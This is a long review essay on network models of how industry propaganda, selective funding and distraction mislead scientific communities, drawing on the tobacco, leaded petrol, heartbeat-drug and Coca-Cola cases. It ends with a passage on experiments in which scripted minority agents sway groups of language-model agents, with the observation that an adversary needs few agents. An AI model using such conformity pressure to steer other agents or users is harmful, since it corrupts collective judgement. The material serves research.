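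A study by Ley, which Lewandowsky and colleagues cite, bears more directly on the psychological version. Ley interviewed scientists whose emails had been requested under freedom-of-information laws. All had changed how they communicated, many censored themselves, and a minority felt less able to express research ideas. These effects harm science, but they don't show that any of the scientists changed their minds about the climate.

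### Why the two models disagree

In one model a single biased member prevents lasting agreement on the truth, while in the other even a large biased minority only delays it. Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the resilience of the scientists in their model to the independent temperature data. They contrast this with models where people have only one another's opinions to go on, in which a committed minority of about 10% can win over everyone else.

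The doctors produce independent data, but their beliefs determine which treatment they collect it on. Once they all prefer A, they stop producing honest data on B, while the company continues to produce its own. Climate scientists, by contrast, never have to give up a better option to check a worse one.

The biased members also behave differently. The company adds its bias to the figures it sends out, so every report leans towards B. The contrarians apply theirs only when they interpret a trend, and they pass on to scientists the real trend over a badly chosen period. Lewandowsky and colleagues call this assumption extremely conservative, and it is important to the comparison.

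Changing either feature can reverse the result. Suppose three clinics always tested B, whatever they believed about it, and every doctor heard from them. The average reported success rate for B would stay near 50.75%, and the other doctors could use A indefinitely despite the company. Now suppose contrarians sent scientists half of all messages and subtracted their bias from each message before sending it. If the climate warmed steadily by 0.02 degrees a year, a bias of 0.015 would only slow the scientists down. A bias above about 0.048 would outweigh the true trend, even counting each scientist's own reading of the record, and the scientists would never accept that the climate was changing.

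## Models of selective funding and of accurate but distracting research

The drug company in the 2015 model had to skew its own reports, which gave doctors who compared sources a chance to notice. Holman and Bruner's 2017 paper describes a company that reports nothing. It only chooses which researchers to fund, and they go on working as before.

### How the heartbeat drugs became standard treatment

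The paper's historical case is drugs for irregular heartbeat. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, first proposed that suppressing irregular beats might prevent heart attacks. But in 1979 he warned that the common drugs could sometimes make the irregularity worse, and said that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The cardiologists around him treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died.

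Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs, and judged them by whether they suppressed the irregular beats. Other researchers tested whether a drug could block an attack they had induced electrically, a method that tended to produce lower estimates of how well the drugs worked.

The manufacturers funded Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended, but the organisers did not put them on stage. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding. The companies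 did not need to change his mind, since he recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978. By 1986, researchers without industry money were using those methods too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by a public body, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, finally measured deaths. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, about 75% of those recruited. By Morganroth's measure, the drugs had already worked for everyone in the comparison. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients who went on taking encainide or flecainide died over an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743. The investigators stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, in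 August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

Selective funding was not the only reason doctors believed in the drugs. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) points out that heart attack survivors with more irregular beats did die more often, so the theory was plausible. He also describes a large marketing campaign whose advertisements played down the risks. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. Holman and Bruner built a simulation to test whether selective funding alone could have been enough.

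### A company that only chooses whom to pay

The simulation is a two-armed bandit with 20 researchers. Withholding treatment succeeds 50% of the time and giving the drug 45%, so the drug does harm. Holman and Bruner made three changes to the usual model:

1. Researchers differ in productivity. Each runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.
2. Researchers differ in method. Each has her own success rates for the two options, drawn at random from a bell curve around the true rates. A wide curve represents a field that disagrees about what counts as a success.
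3. Researchers come and go. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. Her replacement starts with random beliefs and copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any particular one is proportional to how many trials that researcher runs.

The company then pays all researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money only lets them run more trials (20 or 100 a round in the main simulations). It doesn't change their beliefs or methods, and they don't know what the company wants.

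Because of her extra trials, her colleagues see more of her data and more newcomers learn her method. To get an idea of the size of both effects, consider a simplified case in which four of the 20 researchers use a method that records a 55% success rate for the drug, while the others record the true rate of 45%. Each researcher runs 75 trials a round before any funding. The last column gives the number of researchers who must use the favourable method for the community's combined results to put the drug's success rate above 50%, if everyone tests the drug.

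| Extra trials for each favoured researcher | Newcomers who learn the favourable method | Chance that it eventually replaces the other | Researchers needed to tip the combined results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 11 |
| 20 | 24% | about 60% | 9 |
| 100 | 37% | about 95% | 7 |

With 20 extra trials, only a few more newcomers learn the favourable method at first. But each of them can attract company money, so the small advantage compounds, as it does for an inherited trait in a population. (Holman and Bruner's rule for replacing researchers comes from evolutionary biology.) The compounding is slow because a researcher leaves only about once every 50 rounds, whereas the extra data reaches colleagues immediately.

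In the full simulations, even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the odds further. This held in both sparse and dense networks.

The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model cannot be corrupt, because the model includes no way for money to influence them. The simulation is mainly useful for showing that a community can become biased without any corrupt researchers. A historian could not show this from Morganroth's case, because they can never rule out that his funding affected him unconsciously.

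### Why the company needs disagreement about methods

When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no effect, because it had no reason to prefer one researcher over another. The more their methods varied, the easier it was for the company to find researchers whose results favored the drug.

This challenges philosophers of science who recommend variety as a protection against bias, arguing that people with different assumptions catch one another's mistakes. Even without a company in the model, communities were less likely to settle on the better option as their methods became more varied, because many researchers could end up by chance with methods that favoured the worse one. A company pushes the mix of methods consistently in one direction.

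The model does not justify imposing a single method on a field. If cardiologists had all agreed in 1979 to measure heartbeats, the company would have had no need to select researchers, and no Harvard group would have been measuring deaths. The model also leaves out the main benefit of variety, which is that researchers with different methods can argue about which is better. Its agents combine results from different methods as if they all measured the same thing. They never question their own methods, and they can't run a trial that settles which method is right. The model therefore describes a field before its decisive trial, and can't show how long that period would last.

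### Public money that follows productivity

One obvious remedy is to give researchers another source of money. Holman and Bruner added a public funder, modelled on the National Science Foundation, that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. They compared a meritocratic policy, in which the funder counted all of a researcher's trials, with a selective policy, in which it ignored trials the company had paid for.

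The meritocratic policy made the community less reliable because it widened the gap in trials between researchers the company favours and the rest. Researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials, so about half reach the threshold of 75 for a public grant unaided. A researcher with 20 extra trials from the company needs only 55 of her own, and about 90% of such researchers have that many. Before any public grants, favoured researchers run about 27% more trials on average than the rest. If a grant pays for 100 further trials, the gap grows to about 48% under the meritocratic policy. It shrinks to about 16% under the selective policy, because both groups are then equally likely to win a grant. The selective policy significantly improved the community's chances in the simulations.

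Something like the meritocratic policy operated in the heartbeat case, where many industry-funded researchers also had grants from the National Institutes of Health. A funder that judges researchers by their output may favour a quick method, such as measuring heartbeats, even when no company is involved.

The selective policy would be hard to carry out. In the model, the funder knows which trials the company paid for, but many drug trials don't report who paid for them, as the COMFIT database shows. Even a funder with perfect records could subtract only the trials, while years of company support would also have brought the researcher students, textbooks and seats on advisory panels, all of which help an application.

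*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes something similar for universities. They would stop treating industry grants as a sign of good performance, and would use a large share of the grant money for other research. Companies that wanted to behave ethically would fund organisations instead of named individuals. This last proposal addresses industrial selection most directly, because it is harder for a company to choose the method when it can't choose the researcher, though it could still fund a department known for a particular method.

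### When the company has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how much each researcher's method favours its drug. No real sponsor knows this, so the company may seem to succeed only because it was programmed to know whom to fund.

In a 2023 version of the model, the company has to learn which scientists to fund. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards. There are 100 scientists, whose methods vary, and one of two hypotheses is true. In each of 400 rounds, the company decides for each scientist whether to pay for a study. If the result suits the company, it becomes more likely to fund that scientist again, and if not, less likely. It learns nothing about scientists it hasn't funded, so it makes half its choices at random. Without these random choices, it would commit itself to a few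 scientists whose early results happened to be favourable, and would fail.

The company still turned scientists away from the truth, and when their methods varied enough, it could move the consensus to the false hypothesis. This version of the model is also closer to what happened to Winkle, whom the companies funded until his results became inconvenient.

The result is less surprising when the company is the only funder. Only funded scientists do research in this version, so the community sees only research the company has paid for, much as American officials heard little about lead except from Kehoe. A better test is to add a funder that chooses at random. The company could then still mislead the community, but only when methods varied more than before. With the random funder alone, most scientists reached the truth, although fewer did as their methods became more varied.

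This is some support for awarding grants by lottery, which most proposals would do only after screening out weak applications. But the simulation did not include a merit-based funder, so it can't show that a lottery would do better than one. It also assumed the company had enough money to fund every scientist, which few companies have.

### Coca-Cola and exercise

In industrial distraction, a company benefits from accurate research on a different question. For decades Coca-Cola has paid for and publicised research on the benefits of exercise, especially for weight. It funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not accuse anyone of fraud or bad science in its 2017 report on the company's influence over research on sugar, obesity and exercise.

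*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses this case to show how accurate research can mislead a reader who reasons perfectly. It represents her beliefs as a diagram with three boxes, where one arrow runs from sugary drinks to obesity and another from inactivity to obesity. No arrow joins drinks and inactivity, so learning about one does not, by itself, change her beliefs about the other.

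Suppose she starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. The chance that obesity will rise is 10% if neither is a cause, 80% if one is, and 90% if both are. This is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary cases.

| What leads to obesity | Cases | Cases in which obesity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 240 | 24 |
| Inactivity only | 160 | 128 |
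| Sugary drinks only | 360 | 288 |
| Both | 240 | 216 |

She knows obesity has risen, so only the 656 cases in the last column remain possible. Sugary drinks are a cause in 504 of them, which raises her confidence that they are to blame from 60% to 77%.

Coca-Cola now sends her sound research showing that inactivity leads to obesity. That leaves 344 cases, and sugary drinks are a cause in 216 of them, or 63%. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because once she has one good explanation for the rise, she has less need of another.

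The change can be enough to reverse her view of a policy. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would cost 7 and have a benefit of 10 if the drinks cause obesity, but no benefit if they don't. If she is 77% confident that they do, the tax's expected benefit is about 0.7 more than its cost. At 63%, it is about 0.7 less. She goes from supporting the tax to opposing it after reading only true findings, even though there is good evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain.

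In another version of O'Connor and Freeborn's example, the reader knows how common sugary drinks, inactivity and obesity are, and the research changes her view of how strongly inactivity contributes to obesity. If she keeps her estimate of the total the same but attributes more of it to inactivity, she must attribute less to the drinks. In their figures, her estimate of the chance that obesity rises in an active population that drinks a lot of soda falls from 80% to 50%.

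### Is she really misled?

A serious objection to both calculations is that it seems odd to call the effect deception. If the research is accurate, the reader's new beliefs are better informed than her old ones, and 63% is the correct figure given what she knows.

O'Connor and Freeborn's best reply is that she has heard too much about one cause and too little about the other. Suppose other research on soft drinks is five times as likely to exist if they cause obesity as if they don't. If she had read it along with the exercise studies, her confidence would be about 89%, and she would support the tax, but Coca-Cola has no reason to send it to her. On this view, the exercise studies do harm mainly because she reads them without the soft drink research. The company can also choose a cause that few people are thinking about, so that the news has a large effect, and journalists may then exaggerate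 it.

This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. The diagram shows that true findings about one cause can rationally lower someone's confidence in another, but not that she ends up further from the truth, which depends on what else she would have read.

Explaining away also depends on the causes being partly interchangeable. If inactivity multiplied the chance of obesity by the same factor whether or not sugary drinks were a cause, learning about inactivity would not change her opinion of the drinks. O'Connor and Freeborn assume the two causes are independent, but acknowledge that in reality they may be correlated, which would need a more complicated model.

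Companies often choose a distracting cause that puts the responsibility on their customers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that harm from a product usually results from both its design and its users' behaviour, so research on the users can make the design seem less important. The paper is about technology companies, but the point also fits Coca-Cola's emphasis on exercise, which draws attention to customers' choices and away from the company's recipe.

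### False remedies and unwelcome side effects

Exercise is an example of a *distracting cause*. O'Connor and Freeborn describe two other kinds of industrial distraction, one about remedies and one about the effects of policies.

A *distracting mitigation* is something that supposedly makes the product safe. Their examples include cigarette filters, plastic recycling, and the vaccine against tooth decay that the sugar industry helped fund. In their diagram, sugar and the vaccine both have arrows to tooth decay, and the vaccine lowers the chance that sugar increases decay from 90% to 20%. Someone who believes the vaccine works has little reason to eat less sugar.

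This variety usually requires a false or exaggerated claim, because a company with a remedy that worked would not need propaganda. Some remedies, such as carbon capture, are merely uncertain. O'Connor and Freeborn still count it as distraction when fossil fuel companies promote carbon capture cynically, but the case for calling this misleading depends heavily on the companies' motives. The sugar industry's vaccine research was a reasonable gamble for a dental scientist in 1968, whatever the industry hoped to gain from it.

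Companies can promote both a rival cause and a remedy. Tobacco companies publicised asbestos as another cause of lung cancer and filters as a way to make smoking safer. In an example with both, when the reader comes to believe in the remedy, her confidence that the industrial product is to blame falls from 76% to 63%, and her confidence in the rival cause rises from 54% to 77%, because if the product is now safe, something else must be causing the harm.

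A *distracting effect* is a drawback of a policy that the industry opposes. For example, American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for the deaths of whales, and others have stressed the harm that turbines do to birds. Scientists study both problems. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the policy to less global warming and another runs to dead birds. Suppose wind power has an 80% chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 50% chance of a harm worth −1, so its expected value is 0.3. If news about birds raises the estimated chance of harm to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1, and wind power looks like a mistake.

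But the comparison is incomplete, because not building turbines has consequences too. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor 2024), an earlier draft, gives that option a 20% chance of the benefit and a 50% chance of the harm, for an expected value of −0.3. Wind power is still the better choice, even after the news about birds. A careful reader would be misled only if she forgot to ask what happens to birds without wind power, and O'Connor and Freeborn note that fossil fuels harm birds much more seriously. So this variety relies less on rational updating than the other two, and more on getting people to compare a policy with nothing instead of with the alternative.

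### What disclosure misses

The standard response to industry funding is to require researchers to disclose it. Disclosure works best when the payment changed what a researcher wrote. If the company chose her because of what she already believed, the disclosure is accurate but not very informative. Readers learn who paid for her study, but nothing about the researchers and questions the company didn't fund. For example, a complete list of Coca-Cola's grants for exercise research would not include any information about soft drinks.

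*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) warns that disclosing a conflict of interest may also make experts feel free to exaggerate, since they no longer feel guilty about misleading anyone.

Stricter rules on integrity have the same limitation. One set of guidelines recommends protection for whistle-blowers, freedom to publish, independent oversight and a variety of funders. Holman and Bruner approve of these measures but argue that perfect compliance would not have prevented the heartbeat disaster. There was nothing for a whistle-blower to report, dissenters regularly attended the conferences, and the FDA oversaw the whole process. Having a variety of funders may even make matters worse if the others reward productivity.

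### Discounting, and other remedies

Giving less weight to industry-funded work, as Miriam Solomon suggested, would also penalise sound research. A rule that discounted people with company ties would have counted against some of the cardiologists who exposed the harm done by the heartbeat drugs. Discounting soda-funded research on exercise would leave readers less accurately informed about exercise, which is good for them, and would teach them nothing about soda.

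Industry scientists also resent the suggestion. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it "completely irrational", because scientists in companies, government and universities come from the same institutions and have the same training. That argument answers a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't rule out that companies choose among honest scientists. Holman and Bruner think the idea of industrial selection could make these conversations easier, because people can discuss an industry's influence on a field without accusing anyone in it.

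O'Connor and Freeborn would separate industry from research funding more strictly, particularly where profits and public health conflict. A public body could collect a company's money for a subject and decide which laboratories receive it. The company then couldn't pick its preferred methods or pay for only one part of the causal picture. They acknowledge that the company would try to influence the public body, and that the body might reward researchers who were already successful, as in the meritocratic simulation. They think lotteries may help with the second problem. Companies might also give less, which would matter in fields that depend on their money.

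They suggest requiring companies to give context when they publicize research, so that Coca-Cola could promote findings on inactivity only alongside findings on soft drinks and diabetes. Free speech protections would make such a law difficult to write. It would differ from the balanced journalism that slowed learning in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, which gave equal time to both sides of a question that scientists had largely settled. Companies would instead have to report all the important causes, though somebody would still have to decide which those were.

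A slow, expensive trial that measured deaths ended the use of the heartbeat drugs, not any of these remedies. A public institute paid for the trial, which the manufacturers' conference had dismissed as impractical. The result surprised the trial's own safety board, so the institute found the mistake without first having to suspect the researchers who made it.

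## How well the models fit the histories

Holman and Bruner built their models around DES and the heartbeat drugs, and Weatherall and colleagues built theirs around the tobacco campaign. Reproducing those cases is therefore an easy test. A better one is whether the models match details that the builders didn't put in, and industries they didn't have in mind.

### Tobacco, lead and sugar

| Industry | Main tactic | Who came to hold the wrong view | For how long | Closest model |
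|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Sharing favourable studies and funding research on other causes | Smokers, legislators and many doctors | Decades, although researchers agreed by 1964 | Selective sharing |
| Leaded petrol | Paying for nearly all the research | Most experts and officials | About 40 years from 1925 | A biased member with few honest colleagues |
| Sugar | Paying scientists who already agreed, and funding remedies for tooth decay | Disputed | Unknown | Industrial selection and distraction |

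Selective sharing reproduces the main feature of the tobacco case, in which researchers reached the truth while the public remained in doubt. But in many of the simulations the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood, whereas Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the year after the Surgeon General's report. The history looks more like the settings in which the scientists outweigh the propagandist but take longer to persuade anyone, and a delay was all the companies needed. In the earlier example, 20 scientists each treat ten patients a round. A policymaker who listens to ten of them and recognises repeated results gains about 2 more successes than failures a round, compared with 10 without the propagandist. She still reaches the truth, but takes nearly five times as long.

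The size of the effect fits the model less well. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, and in the model a large effect leaves the propagandist with few studies to share. Second-hand smoke, which raises the risk by about 20%, is much closer to the conditions in which selective sharing works best. The campaign about active smoking therefore probably relied more on factors outside the model, such as addiction and the public's unfamiliarity with statistics.

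No model was built around leaded petrol, and none fits it closely. In Holman and Bruner's model of a drug company, honest studies dilute the company's exaggeration, and American lead research had hardly any independent studies until Patterson's work in 1965. However, the doctors in that model start testing the worse drug themselves whenever the company persuades them, and the results from their own patients correct them. American officials allowed leaded petrol for decades without collecting much data of their own. The version of industrial selection in which one company pays for all the research is closer in that respect, but its company has to find a useful scientist among a hundred, while the lead companies already had Kehoe.

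Sugar is the hardest case to match. If the model of industrial selection is right, paying for one review that supported the majority should have had little effect, which is roughly what Johns and Oppenheimer concluded from the archives. Distraction fits the tooth decay programme better, but not completely. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, a reader who believes in the vaccine loses her reason to eat less sugar. But the dental researchers never doubted that sugar caused decay. They only thought it was impractical to ask people to give it up. The industry's money influenced what they worked on more than what they believed, whereas these models measure the industry's success by what people believe.

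### What the models leave out

The scientists in the simplest models don't know who paid for a study. Real scientists often do, and can discount the study accordingly. This may slow them down, since *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) describes simulations in which agents who discounted their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth. Those neighbours were honest, though, so the result may not apply to evidence from a company. In the histories, the bigger obstacle was that readers couldn't tell whom to discount. The 1967 sugar review did not mention the foundation that paid for it, and the 1925 editorial in favour of leaded petrol was unsigned.

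Most of the models also have simulated scientists choose between two answers. This roughly suits the question of whether cigarettes cause cancer, but the dispute over lead was about how much harm each level of exposure causes. Kehoe was right that factory workers below his threshold did not collapse, but he wrongly concluded that lower levels were harmless. These models cannot represent his mistake because their scientists can only choose between "safe" and "dangerous."

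Most of the models also can't predict how long a false belief will last, because they measure time in rounds and nobody knows how many rounds make a year. Lewandowsky and colleagues did use calendar years in their climate simulation, but their simulated public lagged far behind the real one. The models can show that one community takes longer than another to abandon a false belief, but nobody could have used them in 1925 to predict that the error about lead would last 40 years.

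### Changing the numbers and the assumptions

Modellers can check whether a result depends on arbitrary choices by changing those choices and rerunning the model. Philosophers call this *robustness analysis*. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) note in *Robustness analysis* that philosophers disagree about whether a result that survives such changes is better supported, and that learning that a result does not survive can also be useful.

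Zollman found that scientists with fewer links are more reliable, using a model in which the better treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this finding with success rates of up to 70% for the better treatment, studies of one to 6,000 patients, and communities of four to 100 scientists, running each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and studies of 1,000 patients, the advantage of a ring over a complete network was less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and there was no advantage at 52.5% or more.

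In larger communities, sparse links also improved accuracy less and slowed learning more. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rate, the ring found the truth in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network found it in 99.12% of runs and took 20. Few real communities would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

They also point out that withholding data from scientists is an odd remedy for a shortage of data. Scientists could instead keep testing a treatment that looks worse, or require a minimum amount of evidence before they settle a question. Either measure guards against a hasty consensus and lets everyone see all the results.

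Rosenstock and colleagues mainly changed the parameter values, though they also looked briefly at a model whose agents explore. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed Zollman's assumptions about how to represent a theory's success, how scientists interact, and how they judge which theory to work on. The results varied greatly with these conditions, and they concluded that the effect of links on a community's efficiency is "highly context-dependent".

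This criticism is about links between honest scientists, so it does not directly undermine the models of propaganda. Besides removing the double counting, Weatherall and colleagues tested those models by changing which scientists each policymaker heard, and found much the same pattern. They also modelled a journalist who reported only surprising results. This sometimes led policymakers to the wrong theory, but the outcome depended so heavily on study size that they called it ambiguous and left it out of their conclusions. All these variations still assume that there are two treatments and that scientists update their beliefs correctly.

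### Whether it could happen and whether it did

The philosopher Dunja Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A *how-actually explanation* has the form "this happened because of that", and a *how-possibly explanation* has the form "it is possible for this to happen because of that". She thinks that newly proposed, highly simplified models usually provide only the second, weaker kind, and that even then it may be unclear under what real conditions the possibility would hold.

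A how-possibly explanation can still be valuable when someone has claimed that a thing is impossible. Rosenstock and colleagues give the example of W. V. Quine, who argued that words could not get their meaning by convention unless people already had conventions of language. Brian Skyrms later simulated simple processes of learning and evolution that produced such conventions where none existed before. One example was enough to answer Quine, so the model did not have to resemble early humans. The tobacco model similarly shows that honest results can mislead a person who reasons correctly about them.

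Most people particularly want to know whether the tobacco industry's strategy delayed regulation. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that nobody is justified in treating the results of such simulations as information about actual science. They don't think it helps to call the results how-possibly explanations. They would count the models as evidence for philosophical and historical claims only after two kinds of robustness analysis.

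Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model shows more than a bare possibility. They call it a *how-potentially* model, a term from Rosenstock and colleagues for one realistic enough to describe processes that could really occur. They think the simulation and the historians' documents together give strong reasons to believe that the strategy was an important cause of the delay, although they acknowledge that they can't be certain. They add that dependence on theory is not a special weakness of models, because experiments also need theory to get from data to conclusions.

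Their reply defends the mechanism well. The documents show that the companies distributed one-sided selections of research, and the simulation shows that this can mislead careful readers, so it's reasonable to think that it misled some of them. The reply is weaker on the size of the delay, which depends on how many scientists a legislator heard, how large the studies were and how much the companies sent. Nobody has measured these for 1954. Depending on which plausible values are used, the legislator in the model learns the truth after a modest delay or never learns it.

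### Experiments with human groups

Experimenters could also test the models on people. Zollman describes checking whether individuals behave as the model's agents do, or whether whole groups reach the outcome the model predicts.

Mason, Jones and Goldstone ran one of the experiments on groups that search among many solutions, and found that less connected groups did better on the harder searches. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson ran a different kind of experiment, in which people gave estimates and could revise them after seeing other people's. People in a "small world" network, where most links are local and a few are distant, made smaller errors than people in groups where everyone saw everyone's estimates, both individually and collectively. This result contradicts a standard model in which people average their neighbours' opinions.

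Two other experiments found that a group's final estimate leaned towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, as the averaging model implies. That would make a well-connected propagandist unusually effective, although neither experiment included one.

Individuals often don't behave as the models predict, even when their groups do. In experiments where people announce their judgements in turn, groups waste much of their members' private information, as the models predict. But some participants ignore the earlier announcements and rely on their own information, which helps everyone who comes after them.

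None of this tests the propaganda models. Zollman describes no experiment in which a member of the group tries to mislead the others, and he says that many of the field's predictions about whole groups remain untested. The experiments that did include lying or biased informants tested how individuals learn whom to trust, not what happens to a group. Network experiments also have to be small, because it is much easier to change the links among five or ten people than among a thousand.

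### Agents that hold more than one theory

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, question a different assumption. Their *pluralist* agents hold rival theories at the same time, each with its own predictions, and separately track how strongly they favour each theory. *Monist* agents have only one set of estimates, which they adjust as evidence arrives. The scientists in the two-armed bandit model are arguably minimal pluralists, since they divide their credence between two hypotheses, but they share only data, not which hypothesis they favour.

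Hallgren and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two 18th-century theories of burning. In the older theory, a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter. In the newer one, it takes in oxygen and should get heavier. In one simulation, 24 agents saw evidence for phlogiston for 80 rounds, then the evidence changed to favour oxygen. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly and the other 20 saw only a faint version. When agents told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, the 20 became almost certain of oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 did not reach that certainty in the remaining 520 rounds, and moved towards oxygen even more slowly than agents who shared nothing.

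This matters for the histories because doctors and officials learned mostly from verdicts, such as those in reviews and reports, and seldom from raw results. If a few well-informed people can spread the right verdict, a company can presumably spread the wrong one the same way. Hallgren and colleagues did not test that. Their agents don't report selectively or choose their own experiments, and both theories remain available throughout, so the simulations cannot show that pluralism leads to more discoveries. They conclude that network models need pluralist agents, but their results support only the narrower claim that sharing verdicts and sharing predictions have different effects.

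### How a community can mislead itself

A community can also end up with poor theories when nobody wants it to. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists who copy the theories that seem most successful. Between 20 and 200 scientists did 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network (a program that learns patterns from data) trained on the results she had seen. Scientists with poor theories tended to copy parts of better ones, and Louis and Dubova varied how strongly they preferred theories that looked successful.

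They ran the simulation 2,301 times and scored each theory on how well it fitted the data the scientists had collected and how well it described the simulated world. Real scientists never see the second score. As the world became more complicated, theories fitted the data about as well as before but described the world less accurately. This gap appeared even when scientists didn't copy each other, and copying those who seemed successful widened it.

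| Typical error (lower is better) | No preference for successful theories | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of theories | 168 | 114 |
| Best quarter of theories | 68 | 88 |

The figure of 88 comes from the communities that were best at telling good theories from bad. Copying got rid of the worst theories, but it left scientists working on similar ideas, and they missed better ones. It had almost no effect on the quality of the average theory. The scientists would have had no reason to stop copying, because it made their theories look better on the data they had. When Louis and Dubova used an optimisation program to find the habits that made theories look most successful, the result was strong copying.

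Their real-world example is research on Alzheimer's disease, which concentrated for decades on one suspected cause, amyloid plaques in the brain, and led to a string of failed drug trials. Something similar may have happened with dietary fat in the 1960s. Most experts already blamed fat when Hickson paid for his review, and they could have reached that view by following the research that looked most promising. A mistaken consensus is therefore poor evidence of a manipulator unless documents or payments also point to one.

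Manipulators can also exploit copying among researchers. In Holman and Bruner's simulation of the heartbeat drugs, newcomers learned the methods of the most productive researchers, so the company could spread its favourites' methods just by making those researchers more productive.

### Which conclusions hold across the models

Small studies help a manipulator in several models. They produce misleading results that the manipulator can share, let a company run many trials and release the favourable ones, and make it harder for doctors to notice that a source is biased. But large studies protect only against results that mislead by chance. A larger trial that measured only heartbeats would have estimated the drugs' steadying effect more precisely and still missed the deaths.

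The claim that partial reading does harm has broader support among the models. In them, it harms the policymaker who hears few scientists, the doctor linked to few colleagues, the public that hears half its climate news from contrarians, and the reader who receives research on exercise but not on soft drinks. Many of the models share a design that goes back to Bala and Goyal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But the climate and soft drink models have different designs, and partial reading does harm in them too.

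By contrast, the effect of adding links between scientists changes from one model to the next.

| Situation | Effect of more links |
|---|---|
| Honest scientists, very hard question (Zollman's original model) | Faster agreement, more often on the wrong answer |
| Honest scientists, easier question (Rosenstock and colleagues) | Faster agreement, about equally reliable |
| Honest scientists who often try the option they think is worse | Better results |
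| A biased company inside the community (Holman and Bruner) | Doctors use the better drug more often |
| A propagandist aiming at policymakers, hard question (Weatherall and colleagues) | Policymakers do better, because scientists agree sooner |
| A propagandist aiming at policymakers, easy question (Weatherall and colleagues) | Policymakers do worse, because they have less time to learn |
| Evidence that changes direction (Hallgren and colleagues) | Most scientists change their minds sooner |

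Someone deciding how freely a community's members should share results therefore needs to know how hard the question is and whether anyone is trying to mislead them. Communities often know neither until afterwards. If they have to guess, the case for more links seems stronger, because fewer links help only within a narrow range of very hard questions, and a community can guard against hasty agreement in other ways.

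## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Zollman's review of experiments on human groups describes none in which a member tried to mislead the rest. Researchers have now run such experiments many times on AI agents, which are much easier to recruit than people. Each agent is a copy of a *language model*, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. In the usual design, several agents answer a question, see one another's answers, and answer again, over several rounds. The researchers script a few agents to give the same answer every time. These agents form a *committed minority* that never yields, much like the drug company in Holman and Bruner's network. The researchers measure how many of the other agents end up giving the minority's answer.

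The studies differ most in what information the agents have from sources other than one another. Following the majority is a mistake only if an agent has better information to rely on, and in several of these studies the agents had nothing better.

### Conventions and opinions

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, gave groups of 24 agents a question with no right answer. Random pairs of agents each picked a letter from a list, and won points if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the instructions never mentioned a group. The whole group still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. (The models were three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

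The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups tended to settle on certain letters, and it took a much larger minority to move them off one of those. An adversary therefore needs few agents to push a group toward a choice it already favors. A well-known experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these results suggest that language models have no single threshold.

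An agent loses nothing by using another letter, so no agent was misled. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions that people care about. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, mostly in groups of 50 agents. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions, and asked which of the two opinions it supported.

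One formula described nearly all the answers:

chance of choosing opinion A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

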